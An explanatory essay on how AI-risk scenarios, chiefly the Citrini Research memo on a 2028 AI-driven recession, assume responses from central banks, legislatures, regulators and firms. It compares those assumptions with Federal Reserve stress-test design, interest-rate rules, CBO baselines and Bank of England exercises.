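# Modelling how central banks, legislatures and firms respond in AI risk scenarios

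## What an AI scenario assumes about institutions

A scenario about artificial intelligence traces events from an advance in AI to its effects on jobs, banks or lives. Institutions can respond along the way. A central bank can cut interest rates when unemployment rises, and a legislature can send people money or pass a tax. Employers, lenders and insurers also change their behaviour, often sooner. The scenario's writer has to decide what each institution does and when. Leaving out an institution's response amounts to assuming that it does nothing.

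What a scenario assumes about institutions can matter more than the rest of the story. Writing about financial crises in general, Brunnermeier and Landau (2026) say that the impact "depends less on the initial disturbance than on the response to it". The economists Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf take a similar view of AI, based on a formal model. In a column republished as The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, they conclude that monetary and fiscal policy may determine whether the spread of AI brings a boom or a slump.

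Institutional responses are easier to predict in a disruption (job loss, failing companies or a financial crisis) than in a catastrophe (mass harm or a loss of human control over AI systems). In a disruption, the central bank and the legislature keep working under their legal mandates, and past recessions show how they tend to act. A catastrophe has few precedents, may leave only hours to respond where a recession allows months, and can disable the institutions that ought to respond.

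### Terms

A *scenario* is a story, or a set of paths for variables such as unemployment and share prices. It describes what would follow if certain things happened, without claiming that they will. For example, a scenario might show how much mortgage lenders would lose if unemployment reached 10 per cent. A *forecast* states what its author expects to happen, with a stated or implied probability, for example that unemployment will most likely stay below 5 per cent next year.

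A *reaction function* is a rule that specifies what an institution does in each situation it faces. A toy example for a central bank is to cut the interest rate by one percentage point for every point by which unemployment exceeds 4 per cent. Axios' *How the Fed would respond to AI-pocalypse* (2025) describes a reaction function in words. Congress directs the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to pursue maximum employment, so the Fed would probably try to cut rates if companies replaced workers with AI on a large scale. It would be more willing to do so because fast productivity growth would tend to hold inflation down.

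Writers need such rules because of *policy endogeneity*, which means that policy depends on the events a model describes and so can't be treated as an outside input. For example, Salman Ahmed, head of macro at Fidelity International, said in remarks reported by Claims Journal that "the unemployment rate has an impact on policymaking". The alternative is *policy held fixed*, where laws, interest rates or rules stay the same or follow a preset path, whatever happens. This is also a kind of rule. The textbook IS/LM model of output and interest rates has a constant money supply, which Lars Christensen, in The Market Monetarist's *The Forgotten Greenspan Rule*, calls a monetary policy rule that no modern central bank follows. Christensen finds that replacing it with a reaction function changes how the whole model behaves.

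*Automatic stabilisers* are taxes and benefits that cushion a fall in income under existing law, so they need no new decision. A laid-off accountant, for example, draws unemployment insurance and pays less income tax. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for relying on them because nobody yet knows whose jobs AI will take, and unemployment insurance pays whoever turns out to need it. A *discretionary response* needs a new decision, such as a statute, a rescue or an emergency order. The payments that the US government sent to households in 2020 required an act of Congress.

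The *response lag* is the time between an event and the effect of the response, and it includes recognition, decision and implementation. If a slump begins in January, shows up in the statistics in April, Congress votes in June and the money arrives in August, the lag is seven months. The *lower bound* is the level, near zero, below which a central bank cannot usefully cut its interest rate. If the rate is 1 per cent, the bank can cut it by only about one percentage point, however deep the recession.

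### The Citrini memo

Nearly all of these terms matter in *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a story that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published on 22 February 2026. It takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, when US unemployment has just reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 index of large American companies stands 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, is the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. Alap Shah, chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management, contributed the idea for the story.

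The memo's scenario is one of economic disruption. Barro (2026), in *Good Things Are Good*, likewise distinguishes its "mundane financial-crash" scenario from stories about machines that become tyrants. In the memo, AI works exactly as its makers hope, and that success causes the disruption. Firms lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so the companies that sold to them lose revenue and replace more staff to protect their margins. Meanwhile, AI gets better and cheaper, and the cycle repeats.

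The scenario uses an imaginary company to explain why weak demand does not slow the replacement of employees with AI. The company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so a firm that is short of money has a strong reason to buy more AI. The scenario calls the result "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", but such a loop continues without slowing only if each round of cuts causes another at least as large.

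In the memo, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs but account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, so a 2 per cent fall in their employment reduces that spending by 3 to 4 per cent. They also have savings, and keep spending as usual for two or three quarters before they cut back. The official data therefore confirm the slump late, so officials are slow to recognise it even if they make no mistakes.

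In the memo's scenario, the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. In the third quarter, software companies that private equity funds bought with borrowed money begin to default. Life insurers hold much of the debt. Markets crash in November 2027, and by June 2028 house prices in San Francisco are down 11 per cent in a year. It is then uncertain whether borrowers with excellent credit will keep paying their share of $13 trillion in mortgages. If they stop, the memo predicts a fall in shares comparable to the 57 per cent drop in the 2008 crisis.

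The social media post that launched the essay drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. Real markets fell the day after publication, and the Dow Jones index lost about 800 points. CNN's figures, reprinted by the blog Observational Epidemiology (2026), put American Express down 7.2 per cent, DoorDash down 6.6 per cent and the private equity firm KKR down 8.89 per cent. All three companies appear in the memo.

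It is hard to say how much of this the memo caused. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, wrote that it "may have played a role", and described investors already nervous about a Supreme Court ruling against President Trump's tariffs and the new tariffs that followed. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) mentions IBM's fall of about 13 per cent alongside the memo, but that fall has a separate explanation. As Smith (2026) pointed out in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the AI company Anthropic had just revealed that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language. The Nasdaq regained 1.1 per cent on the Tuesday.

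So a scenario with no probability attached may have moved prices as a forecast would. The firm described it in its preface as "a scenario, not a prediction", but Lichtenberg, reporting the next morning, wrote of what the firm "forecasts". A smaller movement is more directly relevant to policy. Emons reported in *The AI Iceberg* that futures contracts on the Fed's interest rate had shifted to show a new low around June 2028, the memo's date. If the memo caused the shift, traders who took the slump seriously also expected the Fed to respond by cutting rates.

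### What each institution does in the memo

The memo has plenty of institutions in it, and most of them do something.

| Institution | Action in the story | Result in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Holds an emergency meeting in November 2027 | The writers report no decision |
| New York and Iowa insurance regulators | Move in November 2027 to make life insurers hold more capital against certain private loans | Insurers must raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and the crisis deepens |
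| The administration | Recognises early that the job losses are structural and considers proposals | No programme by June 2028 |
| Congress | Argues over two bills | No statute by June 2028 |
| Existing taxes and benefits | Benefit payments rise; federal receipts run 12 per cent below official projections | Some cushion, under rules that expect workers to find similar jobs again |
| International Monetary Fund | Opens "preliminary discussions" with India by early 2028, after the rupee falls 18 per cent | No loan by June 2028 |
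| Employers | Replace staff with AI | The loop speeds up |

The scenario assumes an odd pattern of response speeds. Employers respond at once and in full. State insurance regulators respond within months of the first big defaults, but they make matters worse. When they judge the loans riskier, they require insurers to hold more capital, and insurers that cannot raise it have to sell assets. The Fed and Congress, the two institutions that could add to total spending, respond last or not visibly at all.

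The memo says almost nothing about what the Fed does. Its fictional Fed chair is Kevin Warsh, who was President Trump's nominee for the post when the memo came out. The emergency meeting scene ends with Warsh speaking of "a daisy chain of correlated bets". The memo later argues that rate cuts and quantitative easing, the purchase of bonds with newly created money, can repair the financial side of the crisis but "cannot address the real economy engine", because the layoffs are driven by cheap AI rather than tight credit. Even if the Fed cut rates to zero and bought all the bad debt, an AI agent would still do a $180,000 manager's work for $200 a month. The memo never states whether its Fed has cut rates to zero, or at all. The closest hint is a complaint that investors have waited almost a year for "bad news is good news", trading slang for a rally on weak data in the hope of easier money.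 That fits a Fed that has not cut rates equally as well as one whose cuts have failed.

The scenario gives more space to Congress, which is considering two bills four months before a presidential election. The Transition Economy Act would pay displaced workers directly, funded by borrowing and a tax on the computing that runs AI models. The more radical Shared AI Prosperity Act would give the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure and pay households a dividend. Opponents on the right call transfers Marxism and warn that a tax on computing would give China the lead. The left suspects that incumbent companies will help draft the tax to benefit themselves.

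### The dispute over policy

Many critics disputed the memo's economics of prices and spending, arguing that cheaper goods leave buyers with more to spend elsewhere. Critics also challenged its assumptions about institutions. Hybrid Horizons makes this criticism most sharply, calling the premise "that institutions are inert" the memo's weakest support and saying that the official response in the scenario between 2026 and 2028 "is essentially nothing". Axios questioned several of the memo's assumptions, including that higher unemployment would not bring aggressive action from Washington.

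The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that Fed policy "has no problem mattering in this world". The policy analyst Alex Armlovich argued that if production grows while consumption stalls, the cause is "just a failure of monetary & fiscal policy". The remedy is for the Fed to cut rates quickly to zero and for the government then to move income to consumers until spending recovers. Smith wrote in a subtitle that if AI does crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". He also complained that without an explicit macroeconomic model, readers cannot see the memo's assumptions.

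The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within two days with a note, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Flight argued that the memo holds only if labour income collapses and the owners of capital spend nothing. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Flight expects profits to be "reinvested, distributed, taxed, or spent". Taxation gives the government a role again, since it can pass on what it collects.

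Institutions do respond in the memo, so the charge of inertia goes too far. Benefits are paid, regulators act, the Fed meets, and the administration has a plan under discussion. The memo assumes that policy is late and weak, which is easier to defend than assuming no policy at all. Critics should instead ask why these particular institutions would be this slow and do this little.

The memo's defence is that "Policy response has always lagged economic reality". This is fair as history, but a delay as long as the memo's needs its own argument. The memo ends more than a year after the recession starts and seven months after the crash, with no statute or reported rate cut in that time.

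They can also point to their stated purpose, which was to prepare readers for a "left tail" risk, a bad outcome of low probability. Such a scenario requires only that weak policy be possible, and the Fed may fail to act even when it can. Shah was plainly hoping for a better response than the fictional one, and two days after publication was calling for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). On this reading, weak policy is an assumption of the scenario, like the pace of AI progress, and belongs in the preface. The writers instead let it emerge from the plot, where it looks like a consequence of AI.

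### What would justify late and weak policy

To justify how its Fed behaves, the scenario would have to specify an interest rate and show either that it reaches the lower bound or that cuts stop working before then. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* sets out what the argument would require. In it, AI shifts income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners of capital, who save most of it. Output falls if those savings exceed what firms will invest at any interest rate the central bank can reach. In Imas's example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20, and labour's share of income drops from 60 per cent to 5 per cent. Investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to over 50 per cent to keep output where it was, which Imas considers unrealistic.

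The memo's own figures are much milder, with labour's share falling from 56 per cent to 46. At Imas's spending rates, moving ten points of income from workers to owners removes seven points of consumption. To make up for that, investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to about 22, or the government could borrow and spend the difference. Seven per cent of output is a very large sum, but the memo itself cites Washington's deficits of 15 per cent during the pandemic. The scenario therefore needs a reason why neither lower interest rates nor public borrowing would fill the gap. Imas expects political pressure to bring new social insurance or a public wealth fund before output starts to shrink.

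Remarks by the Fed governor Lisa Cook give the memo some support, though less than it first appears. In *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, on 24 February 2026, Cook said that ordinary monetary policy might be unable to relieve unemployment caused by AI without also raising inflation. She had in mind an economy that keeps growing strongly while displaced workers look for jobs. In such an economy, rising unemployment need not mean that demand is short, and cutting rates mostly pushes up prices. The memo's economy, however, is in recession and close to what the memo calls "a deflationary spiral". A central bank facing falling prices has no reason to fear that a rate cut will cause inflation, so the memo cannot consistently assume both deflation and Cook's reason for restraint.

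The memo concedes that the United States "prints the currency it spends" and will not default, so a shortage of money cannot be what stops the two bills in Congress. The remaining explanation is the quarrel between the parties, which would have to survive 10.2 per cent unemployment in an election year. David Beckworth, who interviewed the economist Basil Halperin about the memo in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), expects instead that public unrest would push members of Congress towards sending cheques. The memo partly answers this by suggesting that legislators accepted huge deficits in the pandemic because everyone understood the emergency to be temporary, whereas workers replaced by AI will need support for much longer. Past votes could test whether legislatures treat lasting losses differently from temporary ones, but the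 memo cites none.

The writers would need to justify separately their assumption about insurance regulators, who could delay a capital rule or phase it in over years if they saw that it would force panic sales. They would also need dates and amounts for every institution. A package that passes in August 2028 would still pay mortgages in September, so to show that it comes too late, they would have to say how many households and firms default in each month of delay and how many of those losses later money could not undo.

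## How bank regulators treat policy in adverse scenarios

A *stress test* estimates whether banks or other firms would survive a specified adverse scenario. The Federal Reserve runs one on the largest US banks every year, and its 2026 scenario is much like the Citrini memo. Unemployment peaks at 10 per cent, compared with 10.2 in the memo, and share prices fall by about 58 per cent, compared with 38. The memo does not specify whether the Fed had cut interest rates, but the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* gives a short-term rate for every quarter. The rate falls from 3.7 per cent at the end of 2025 to 0.1 per cent by the second quarter of 2026 and stays there until the scenario ends in early 2029.

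That rate cut changes what banks earn and what their bonds are worth, but it cannot reduce job losses, because of the order in which the Fed's staff build the scenario.

### How the Fed builds its scenario

The staff start with a story in which investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk, the prices of shares and other risky assets fall, and financial markets work badly for some months. Households spend less, firms cut jobs and investment, and the recession spreads abroad. The story does not explain why investors lose their appetite for risk, so it would fit a collapse in AI shares as well as a war. It includes no new laws or bank rescues.

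The Fed sets the path of unemployment first and then fits other measures of economic activity to it, a practice that the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) dates back to 2013. For unemployment and several other variables, staff follow a "guide", a published rule for how far the variable should move. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026), unemployment must rise by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, or to 10 per cent, whichever is higher. If unemployment starts at 4.5 per cent, a 5-point rise would reach only 9.5 per cent, so the 10 per cent figure applies.

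A small model then supplies output, incomes, inflation and the short-term interest rate.

| Variable | How the Fed sets it | Path in the 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Guide: up 3 to 5 points, or to 10 per cent if that is higher | 4.5 to 10 per cent by the third quarter of 2027 |
| House prices | Guide: ratio to disposable income falls at least 25 per cent, or to its low after the 2007–09 crisis | Down about 30 per cent |
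| Commercial property prices | Guide: down 30 to 45 per cent | Down 39 per cent |
| Share prices | Guide: down about 50 per cent, adjusted for the past year's change | Down about 58 per cent |
| Output (real GDP) | Model, from unemployment | Down 4.6 per cent |
| Consumer price inflation | Model, from unemployment | 2.8 to 1 per cent by the end of 2026 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | Model, from inflation, output and unemployment | 3.7 to 0.1 per cent |
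| Ten-year Treasury yield | Guide down to its low point, then the model | 4.1 to 2.3 per cent |

Several guides make the shock larger after a boom. The guide for share prices, for example, adds half of the 16 per cent rise in 2025 to the standard fall of 50 per cent, giving a fall of 58 per cent. One commenter called the scenario implausible, noting that shares lost less in the 2007–09 crisis (48 per cent, by the Fed's measure). The Federal Reserve replied that scenarios should be forward-looking, and that assuming a bigger fall after prices have risen protects banks if valuations drop.

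The model uses Okun's law, a rule of thumb, to estimate output from unemployment. The Federal Reserve's *Macroeconomic Model Guide* (2025) lowers output by 1.4 per cent for each point that unemployment rises. A rise of 5.5 points therefore lowers output by about 7.7 per cent relative to its trend. The trend keeps growing in the meantime, so output actually falls by 4.6 per cent.

### The interest rate rule

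The short-term rate comes from a version of the Taylor rule, a formula named after the economist John Taylor that sets the central bank's rate from inflation and the amount of slack in the economy. It is a reaction function in the full sense, with numbers. In words, the model guide's equation adds up four terms each quarter:

- 0.85 × last quarter's rate
- plus 0.15 × (the neutral real interest rate + inflation + half the gap between inflation and its target)
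- plus 0.15 × the output gap, counted only when output is below its potential
- minus 0.85 × the rise in unemployment over the past two quarters, counted only when unemployment is rising and already above its natural rate

The model uses a lower bound of 0.125 per cent whenever the calculated rate falls below it. The staff justify this bound by noting that the Fed has never set a negative rate and that its officials have shown little interest in doing so.

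An example with invented numbers shows how fast the rule cuts the rate. Suppose the rate is 3.7 per cent, inflation is 2.5 per cent against a target of 2 per cent, and the neutral real rate is 1 per cent. Unemployment then jumps by 1.5 points in a quarter, and output drops 2 per cent below potential. The rule's four terms are 3.15, 0.56, minus 0.30 and minus 1.28, so the new rate is about 2.1 per cent. If unemployment jumps by another 1.5 points in the next quarter and the output gap doubles, the sum falls below zero and the rate hits its floor. Nearly all of the second cut comes from the unemployment term.

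Actual central banks are slower than the modelled Fed. In the historical data that the Federal Reserve publishes with its scenarios, the three-month rate took five quarters to fall from 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2007 to 0.3 per cent at the end of 2008. The modelled Fed makes a cut of similar size in two quarters. It has no recognition lag, because its rule uses the current quarter's unemployment figure, which officials would not yet have, and no decision lag, because no committee has to agree.

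Although the rule acts quickly, it has no effect on the recession. Unemployment determines the rate but does not respond to it, because the guide has already fixed the unemployment path for all 13 quarters. If the Fed deleted the rate cut from the scenario, unemployment would still be 10 per cent in the third quarter of 2027.

The Fed modelled its adverse scenario on American recessions since the Second World War. In most of them, the central bank cut rates and Congress took some action to support incomes, so the scenario's 10 per cent peak in unemployment is roughly what a very bad recession produces after the usual policy response. Anyone writing an AI scenario who starts from that figure and then subtracts the effect of a rate cut would be counting the same cut twice.

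### Where fiscal policy enters

The Fed appears to assume some fiscal response, judging by the equation for household income, although none of the scenario's 28 variables measures government spending, taxes or emergency lending.

For each percentage point that unemployment rises, the model raises disposable income relative to output by 0.58 per cent of GDP, so a rise of 5.5 points adds 3.2 per cent of GDP. The Federal Reserve attributes the pattern partly to "higher transfer payments" (benefits and other payments from the government) in recessions since the 1990s. As a result, real disposable income falls by only about 1 per cent in the scenario, while real output falls by 4.6 per cent.

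The staff estimated this equation on data from 1967 to 2019, a period that includes both automatic unemployment insurance payments and the tax rebates and extended benefits that Congress voted for in 2008 and 2009. A single coefficient cannot separate the two, so the scenario includes the average effect of past automatic stabilisers and discretionary responses without distinguishing them. Some of this effect also reaches house prices, because the staff's guide uses the ratio of prices to disposable income, and a given fall in that ratio means a smaller fall in prices if incomes hold up.

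Whether that average suits an AI scenario depends on who loses work and for how long. Unemployment insurance replaces a smaller share of a high salary than of a low one, and it runs out. The Fed's coefficient therefore probably needs adjusting for a scenario in which well-paid office workers lose their jobs permanently.

### The market shock and the losses

Banks with large trading businesses face an additional test, the global market shock. It applies a sudden change in market prices to the positions they held on one date, which for the 2026 test was 17 October 2025. The losses are recorded in the first quarter of the scenario and are not reversed later.

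In the market shock, investors come to expect persistently high inflation, as in the oil crisis of the 1970s, and Treasury yields rise at every maturity. In the recession, yields fall. The same bank can therefore lose money in its trading business because yields have risen and gain on the bonds it holds elsewhere because they have fallen. The combination makes little sense as a story, but it prevents a bank from passing by betting everything on one direction for rates. The largest trading and custody banks must also absorb the sudden default of their biggest counterparty, excluding certain governments, central clearing houses and international bodies.

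The Fed then runs each bank's data and the scenario through its loss models. In its June results, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of nearly $708 billion for the 32 banks tested. Their combined common equity tier 1 ratio, which compares shareholders' capital with risk-weighted assets, falls from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent before recovering to 12.7 per cent. The regulatory minimum is 4.5 per cent.

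The results also give a rare measure of how much an assumed interest rate affects bank capital. The ten-year yield fell by 3.3 percentage points in the 2025 scenario but by only 1.8 in the 2026 scenario. Existing bonds gain value when yields fall, so the smaller fall gave banks smaller gains. According to the breakdown in the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*, this lowered capital by 0.2 points compared with the year before. Net interest income (what banks earn on loans and securities minus what they pay for funding) added 0.5 points, partly because rates stayed higher and partly because banks were already earning more. A deep rate cut can therefore help or hurt a bank, depending on what it owns and how it funds itself.

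### Why a capital test leaves out rescues

The test leaves out bailouts because Congress told the Fed to find out whether each bank has enough capital to absorb losses in adverse conditions. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The *stress capital buffer* equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio under stress plus four quarters of planned dividends.

If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12 per cent to 8 per cent in the stress test and its dividends come to half a percentage point, its buffer is 4.5 per cent. If the scenario included a government rescue that halved the fall, the buffer would shrink to 2.5 per cent, and the bank could pay the other two points to its shareholders. It would then enter a real recession needing the rescue that the test had assumed. The Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) makes this caution a general principle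 of "conservatism", under which staff should choose, among reasonable assumptions, those that produce larger losses or lower revenue.

The Fed had designed its 2020 stress-test scenario before Covid-19 arrived, and by June actual unemployment was already above the scenario's peak of 10 per cent. The Fed added a sensitivity analysis with a quick recovery, a slow recovery, and a recovery followed by a second slump. In these scenarios, unemployment peaked at between 15.6 and 19.5 per cent, and loan losses across 34 banks ranged from $560 billion to $700 billion. The banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12 per cent to between 9.5 and 7.7 per cent. The Fed said these figures left out the effects of stimulus payments and expanded unemployment insurance, which Congress had passed in March.

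Those payments were very large. In the second quarter of 2020, real output shrank at an annual rate of 28 per cent while real disposable income grew at an annual rate of 46 per cent, according to the historical data in the Federal Reserve's scenario document. Unemployment averaged 13 per cent in that quarter but fell to 6.8 per cent by the end of the year, and house prices rose through the year. Actual loan losses were far below $560 billion.

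The Fed needed to know what banks could withstand if Congress let the support lapse, which was a real possibility that summer. The analysis served that purpose, though it would have been a bad forecast. The Fed used the results to stop large banks from buying back their shares and to cap their dividends. Someone who quoted the $700 billion as the expected cost of the pandemic would have misread it. Readers of AI scenarios can make the same mistake when a writer has a good reason to leave out policy but doesn't say that it was left out.

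### How an assumed rate cut can hide a risk

Leaving out rescues makes a test harsher. Assuming that the central bank cuts rates can make it gentler, and before 2023 it did.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when yields were low. The three-month Treasury rate then rose from 0.1 per cent in late 2021 to 4.6 per cent in early 2023, and the ten-year yield rose from 1.6 per cent to 3.9 per cent by the end of 2022. Someone who bought a ten-year bond at a yield of 1.6 per cent and sold it a year later at 3.9 per cent would have lost about 17 per cent of its price. When depositors learned of the bank's losses, they rushed to withdraw their money.

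Silicon Valley Bank had never gone through the Fed's supervisory stress test. Under the rules of the time, banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets generally took part only every other year, and the bank, which had grown quickly, was not due for its first test until 2024. An earlier test probably would not have caught the problem. The Fed's 2022 scenario was a recession in which short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term yields fell, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The bank could also leave unrealised losses on many of its bonds out of its regulatory capital.

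The mistake was to treat one kind of recession as the only kind. When demand collapses, inflation falls and the central bank cuts rates, but when inflation is the problem, the central bank raises rates while the economy weakens, and different banks are in danger. After the bank failures, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for testing banks against several scenarios because a single one cannot cover the range of risks.

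The Bank of England had already been doing something similar. In its 2022–23 test, inflation averaged about 11 per cent for three years and the Bank's policy rate rose to 6 per cent. In 2024 it ran two scenarios with deep recessions, one in which the policy rate rose to 9 per cent and another in which it fell to 0.1 per cent. The 2025 test returned to a single scenario, in which the rate peaks at 8 per cent while output falls by 5 per cent and unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent. British banks must therefore show that they could survive a recession in which the central bank raises borrowing costs.

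On 30 September 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 for new stress test rules (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the averaging starts in 2028, and banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year. The Fed will count only the more damaging one. It could therefore test both rising and falling yields in the same year. The shocks would still not test a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, whose bonds were not in a trading book.

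Barr cast the dissenting vote, warning that the changes would weaken both the test and the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, goes further. According to 鲍, he considers the exercise increasingly hollow and thinks the Fed should use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses instead of using it to set capital requirements. This criticism has some merit, because the more precisely a bank can predict the scenario, the easier it becomes to prepare for that scenario and no other.

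### Letting the firms react

Banks also respond to a crisis, and regulators differ in how much of this response their stress tests allow. The EU-wide test, which the European Banking Authority coordinates every two years, uses a *static balance sheet*. When a loan matures during the scenario, the bank must replace it with a similar one. It may not shrink, sell its worst assets or raise new capital. This makes banks' results comparable and stops banks from promising measures they would never manage in a real crisis. The Fed also keeps the size of each bank's balance sheet constant. The Bank of England lets banks propose some actions, such as cutting costs, but expects them to keep meeting demand for credit.

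Assuming a static balance sheet holds firms' behaviour fixed, and it has the same weakness as holding policy fixed. In a real crisis, banks cut lending and sell assets. Each has sensible reasons for doing so, but together they make the crisis worse. A test that leaves out these reactions measures the banks' initial losses but misses the damage they would do to everyone else. The capital requirements that forced asset sales in the Citrini memo would have no effect in such a model.

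To study those reactions, the Bank of England ran a system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended in November 2024. It presented about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms with a sudden market shock. It asked whether they would sell assets, which ones and to whom, and whether they would borrow more and from which bank. The Bank then added up the answers, worked out the effects on prices and the availability of funding, and ran a second round with the firms that took those effects into account.

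Some funds expected to borrow more from banks through repo (short-term loans secured on bonds) than the banks intended to lend. No single firm could have discovered this from its own books. The method is limited because firms may misjudge their own behaviour or describe it too favourably, and nobody loses money over a wrong answer. Even so, two rounds of questions revealed a conflict that assuming a static balance sheet would have ruled out.

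In 2026 the European Central Bank ran a *reverse stress test*, which works backwards from a failure to the events that would produce it. It told each of the 110 or so banks it supervises directly to assume a fall of at least three percentage points in its capital ratio, and to work out which geopolitical events could cause that fall.

The same approach would suit a scenario writer who is unsure about policy. Citrini could have started from its scenario's ending, a deep slump with no reported rate cut, and asked what would have to be true for the Fed not to cut rates. Inflation could be high, rates could already be at zero, or officials might believe that cuts had stopped working. Each answer implies other facts that should appear in the story.

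### AI in official tests

The Fed's 2026 scenario does not mention AI, although its 58 per cent fall in share prices would cover most versions of an AI crash. There has been more pressure for an AI-specific test in Britain, where the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in January 2026 to run one. The Bank had by then begun a second system-wide exercise, on private equity and private credit, a subject close to the memo's chain of defaults. The Fed's test of 32 banks would pick up losses from those defaults only if they reached the banks.

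The existing tests can represent a fall in AI shares fairly easily. Job losses caused by successful AI are harder to represent, because the Fed's model ties unemployment to falling output. Given a 5.5-point rise in unemployment, the model produces a recession with low inflation, whatever caused the rise. But output might well grow if machines are doing the work of the people who lost their jobs.

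The interest rate rule has the same problem. Suppose unemployment rises by 1.5 points over two quarters while output stays at its potential and inflation is 3 per cent. Starting from 3.7 per cent, with the same neutral rate as before, the rule cuts the interest rate to about 2.5 per cent. But the rule responds to unemployment only when it is above its natural rate. If AI has also raised the natural rate by 1.5 points, the rule gives 3.8 per cent, a slight increase. Lisa Cook's doubt that rate cuts could help workers displaced by AI depends on whether the natural rate has risen. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so two modellers with the same data could defend either answer.

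In its design policy, the Fed accepts that "historical relationships between macroeconomic variables could change over time" and allows for events with no precedent, which leaves room for an AI scenario. In practice, though, the Fed is moving towards predictability. It acknowledges that setting a standard overall severity for each year's scenario "deemphasizes salient risks", which would include new ones. An AI scenario would fit more naturally in a separate exploratory exercise with no effect on capital requirements. In that exercise, staff could let output rise along with unemployment and test the same banks under both versions of the interest rate.

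## Deciding whether to hold policy fixed

Whether to hold policy fixed depends on what the scenario is for. Leaving out government rescues is appropriate when testing bank capital, but it would make a forecast less accurate because governments usually step in during a deep crisis.

| Purpose | What to assume about policy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sizing a buffer | No rescues or new laws. Interest rates follow a rule, with at least one run in which they rise | The buffer has to work when help does not come |
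| Showing the cost of inaction | Policy fixed at existing law, while households and firms react | The gap between this run and a run with action is the cost of inaction |
| Comparing policies | The policy under study fixed at each option in turn, while other institutions follow the same rules in every run | Any difference in the results then comes from the policy |
| Forecasting | A range of responses, each with a probability | The response is part of what will happen |
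| Finding where a response would fail | A range of responses, from prompt to late, weak or harmful | The runs show how much delay or weakness the economy can take |

If a scenario holds policy fixed at existing law, automatic stabilisers such as unemployment insurance still operate. A writer who leaves out unemployment insurance is modelling the effect of abolishing it, which perhaps nobody is proposing.

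When a modeller compares policies, other institutions should follow the same rule in every run, though their actions will usually differ between runs. If Congress sends households money, unemployment rises less and the Fed has less reason to cut interest rates. A modeller who copies the lower interest rates from the run without payments would overstate how much the payments help the recovery.

### The current-law baseline

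The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. It holds most policy fixed because the Budget Act requires its projections to assume that current tax and spending laws will generally stay in place, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). The agency measures policy options against this baseline, as CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. If CBO included its guesses about what Congress would do in the baseline, a bill it already expected to pass would appear to cost nothing.

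In its February baseline, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt held by the public would rise from 101 per cent of GDP to 120 per cent in 2036, above the 1946 record of 106 per cent. The budget projections reflect laws in place on 14 January 2026, and the economic forecast behind them uses trade policy as of 20 November 2025.

New policy made the previous baseline out of date within a year. The 2025 reconciliation act, a large package of tax and spending changes, added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits for 2026 to 2035, while higher tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion. Changes in the economy matter much less, at least in normal times. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* presents four scenarios with a less favourable economy, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to ten-year deficits. The 2025 act added about twelve times as much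 as the worst of them. A severe slump would narrow that ratio, but reading the baseline as a forecast still ignores new policy, which is the thing most likely to change it.

CBO's projections assume that Congress leaves the law unchanged but that the Fed responds to the economy. For example, CBO expects the Fed to cut its interest rate in 2026 to protect the labour market. This approach suits an agency that advises Congress, because it shows legislators what happens if they do nothing.

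Even "current law" projections have exceptions. When the Social Security trust funds run out, the law requires benefits to fall to what incoming revenue can cover. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns on the national debt, puts the average cut to retirement and survivor benefits at 28 per cent in *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). But CBO assumes that the government keeps paying benefits in full. Over the next decade, the Social Security and other affected trust funds run deficits of $3.0 trillion after they become insolvent.

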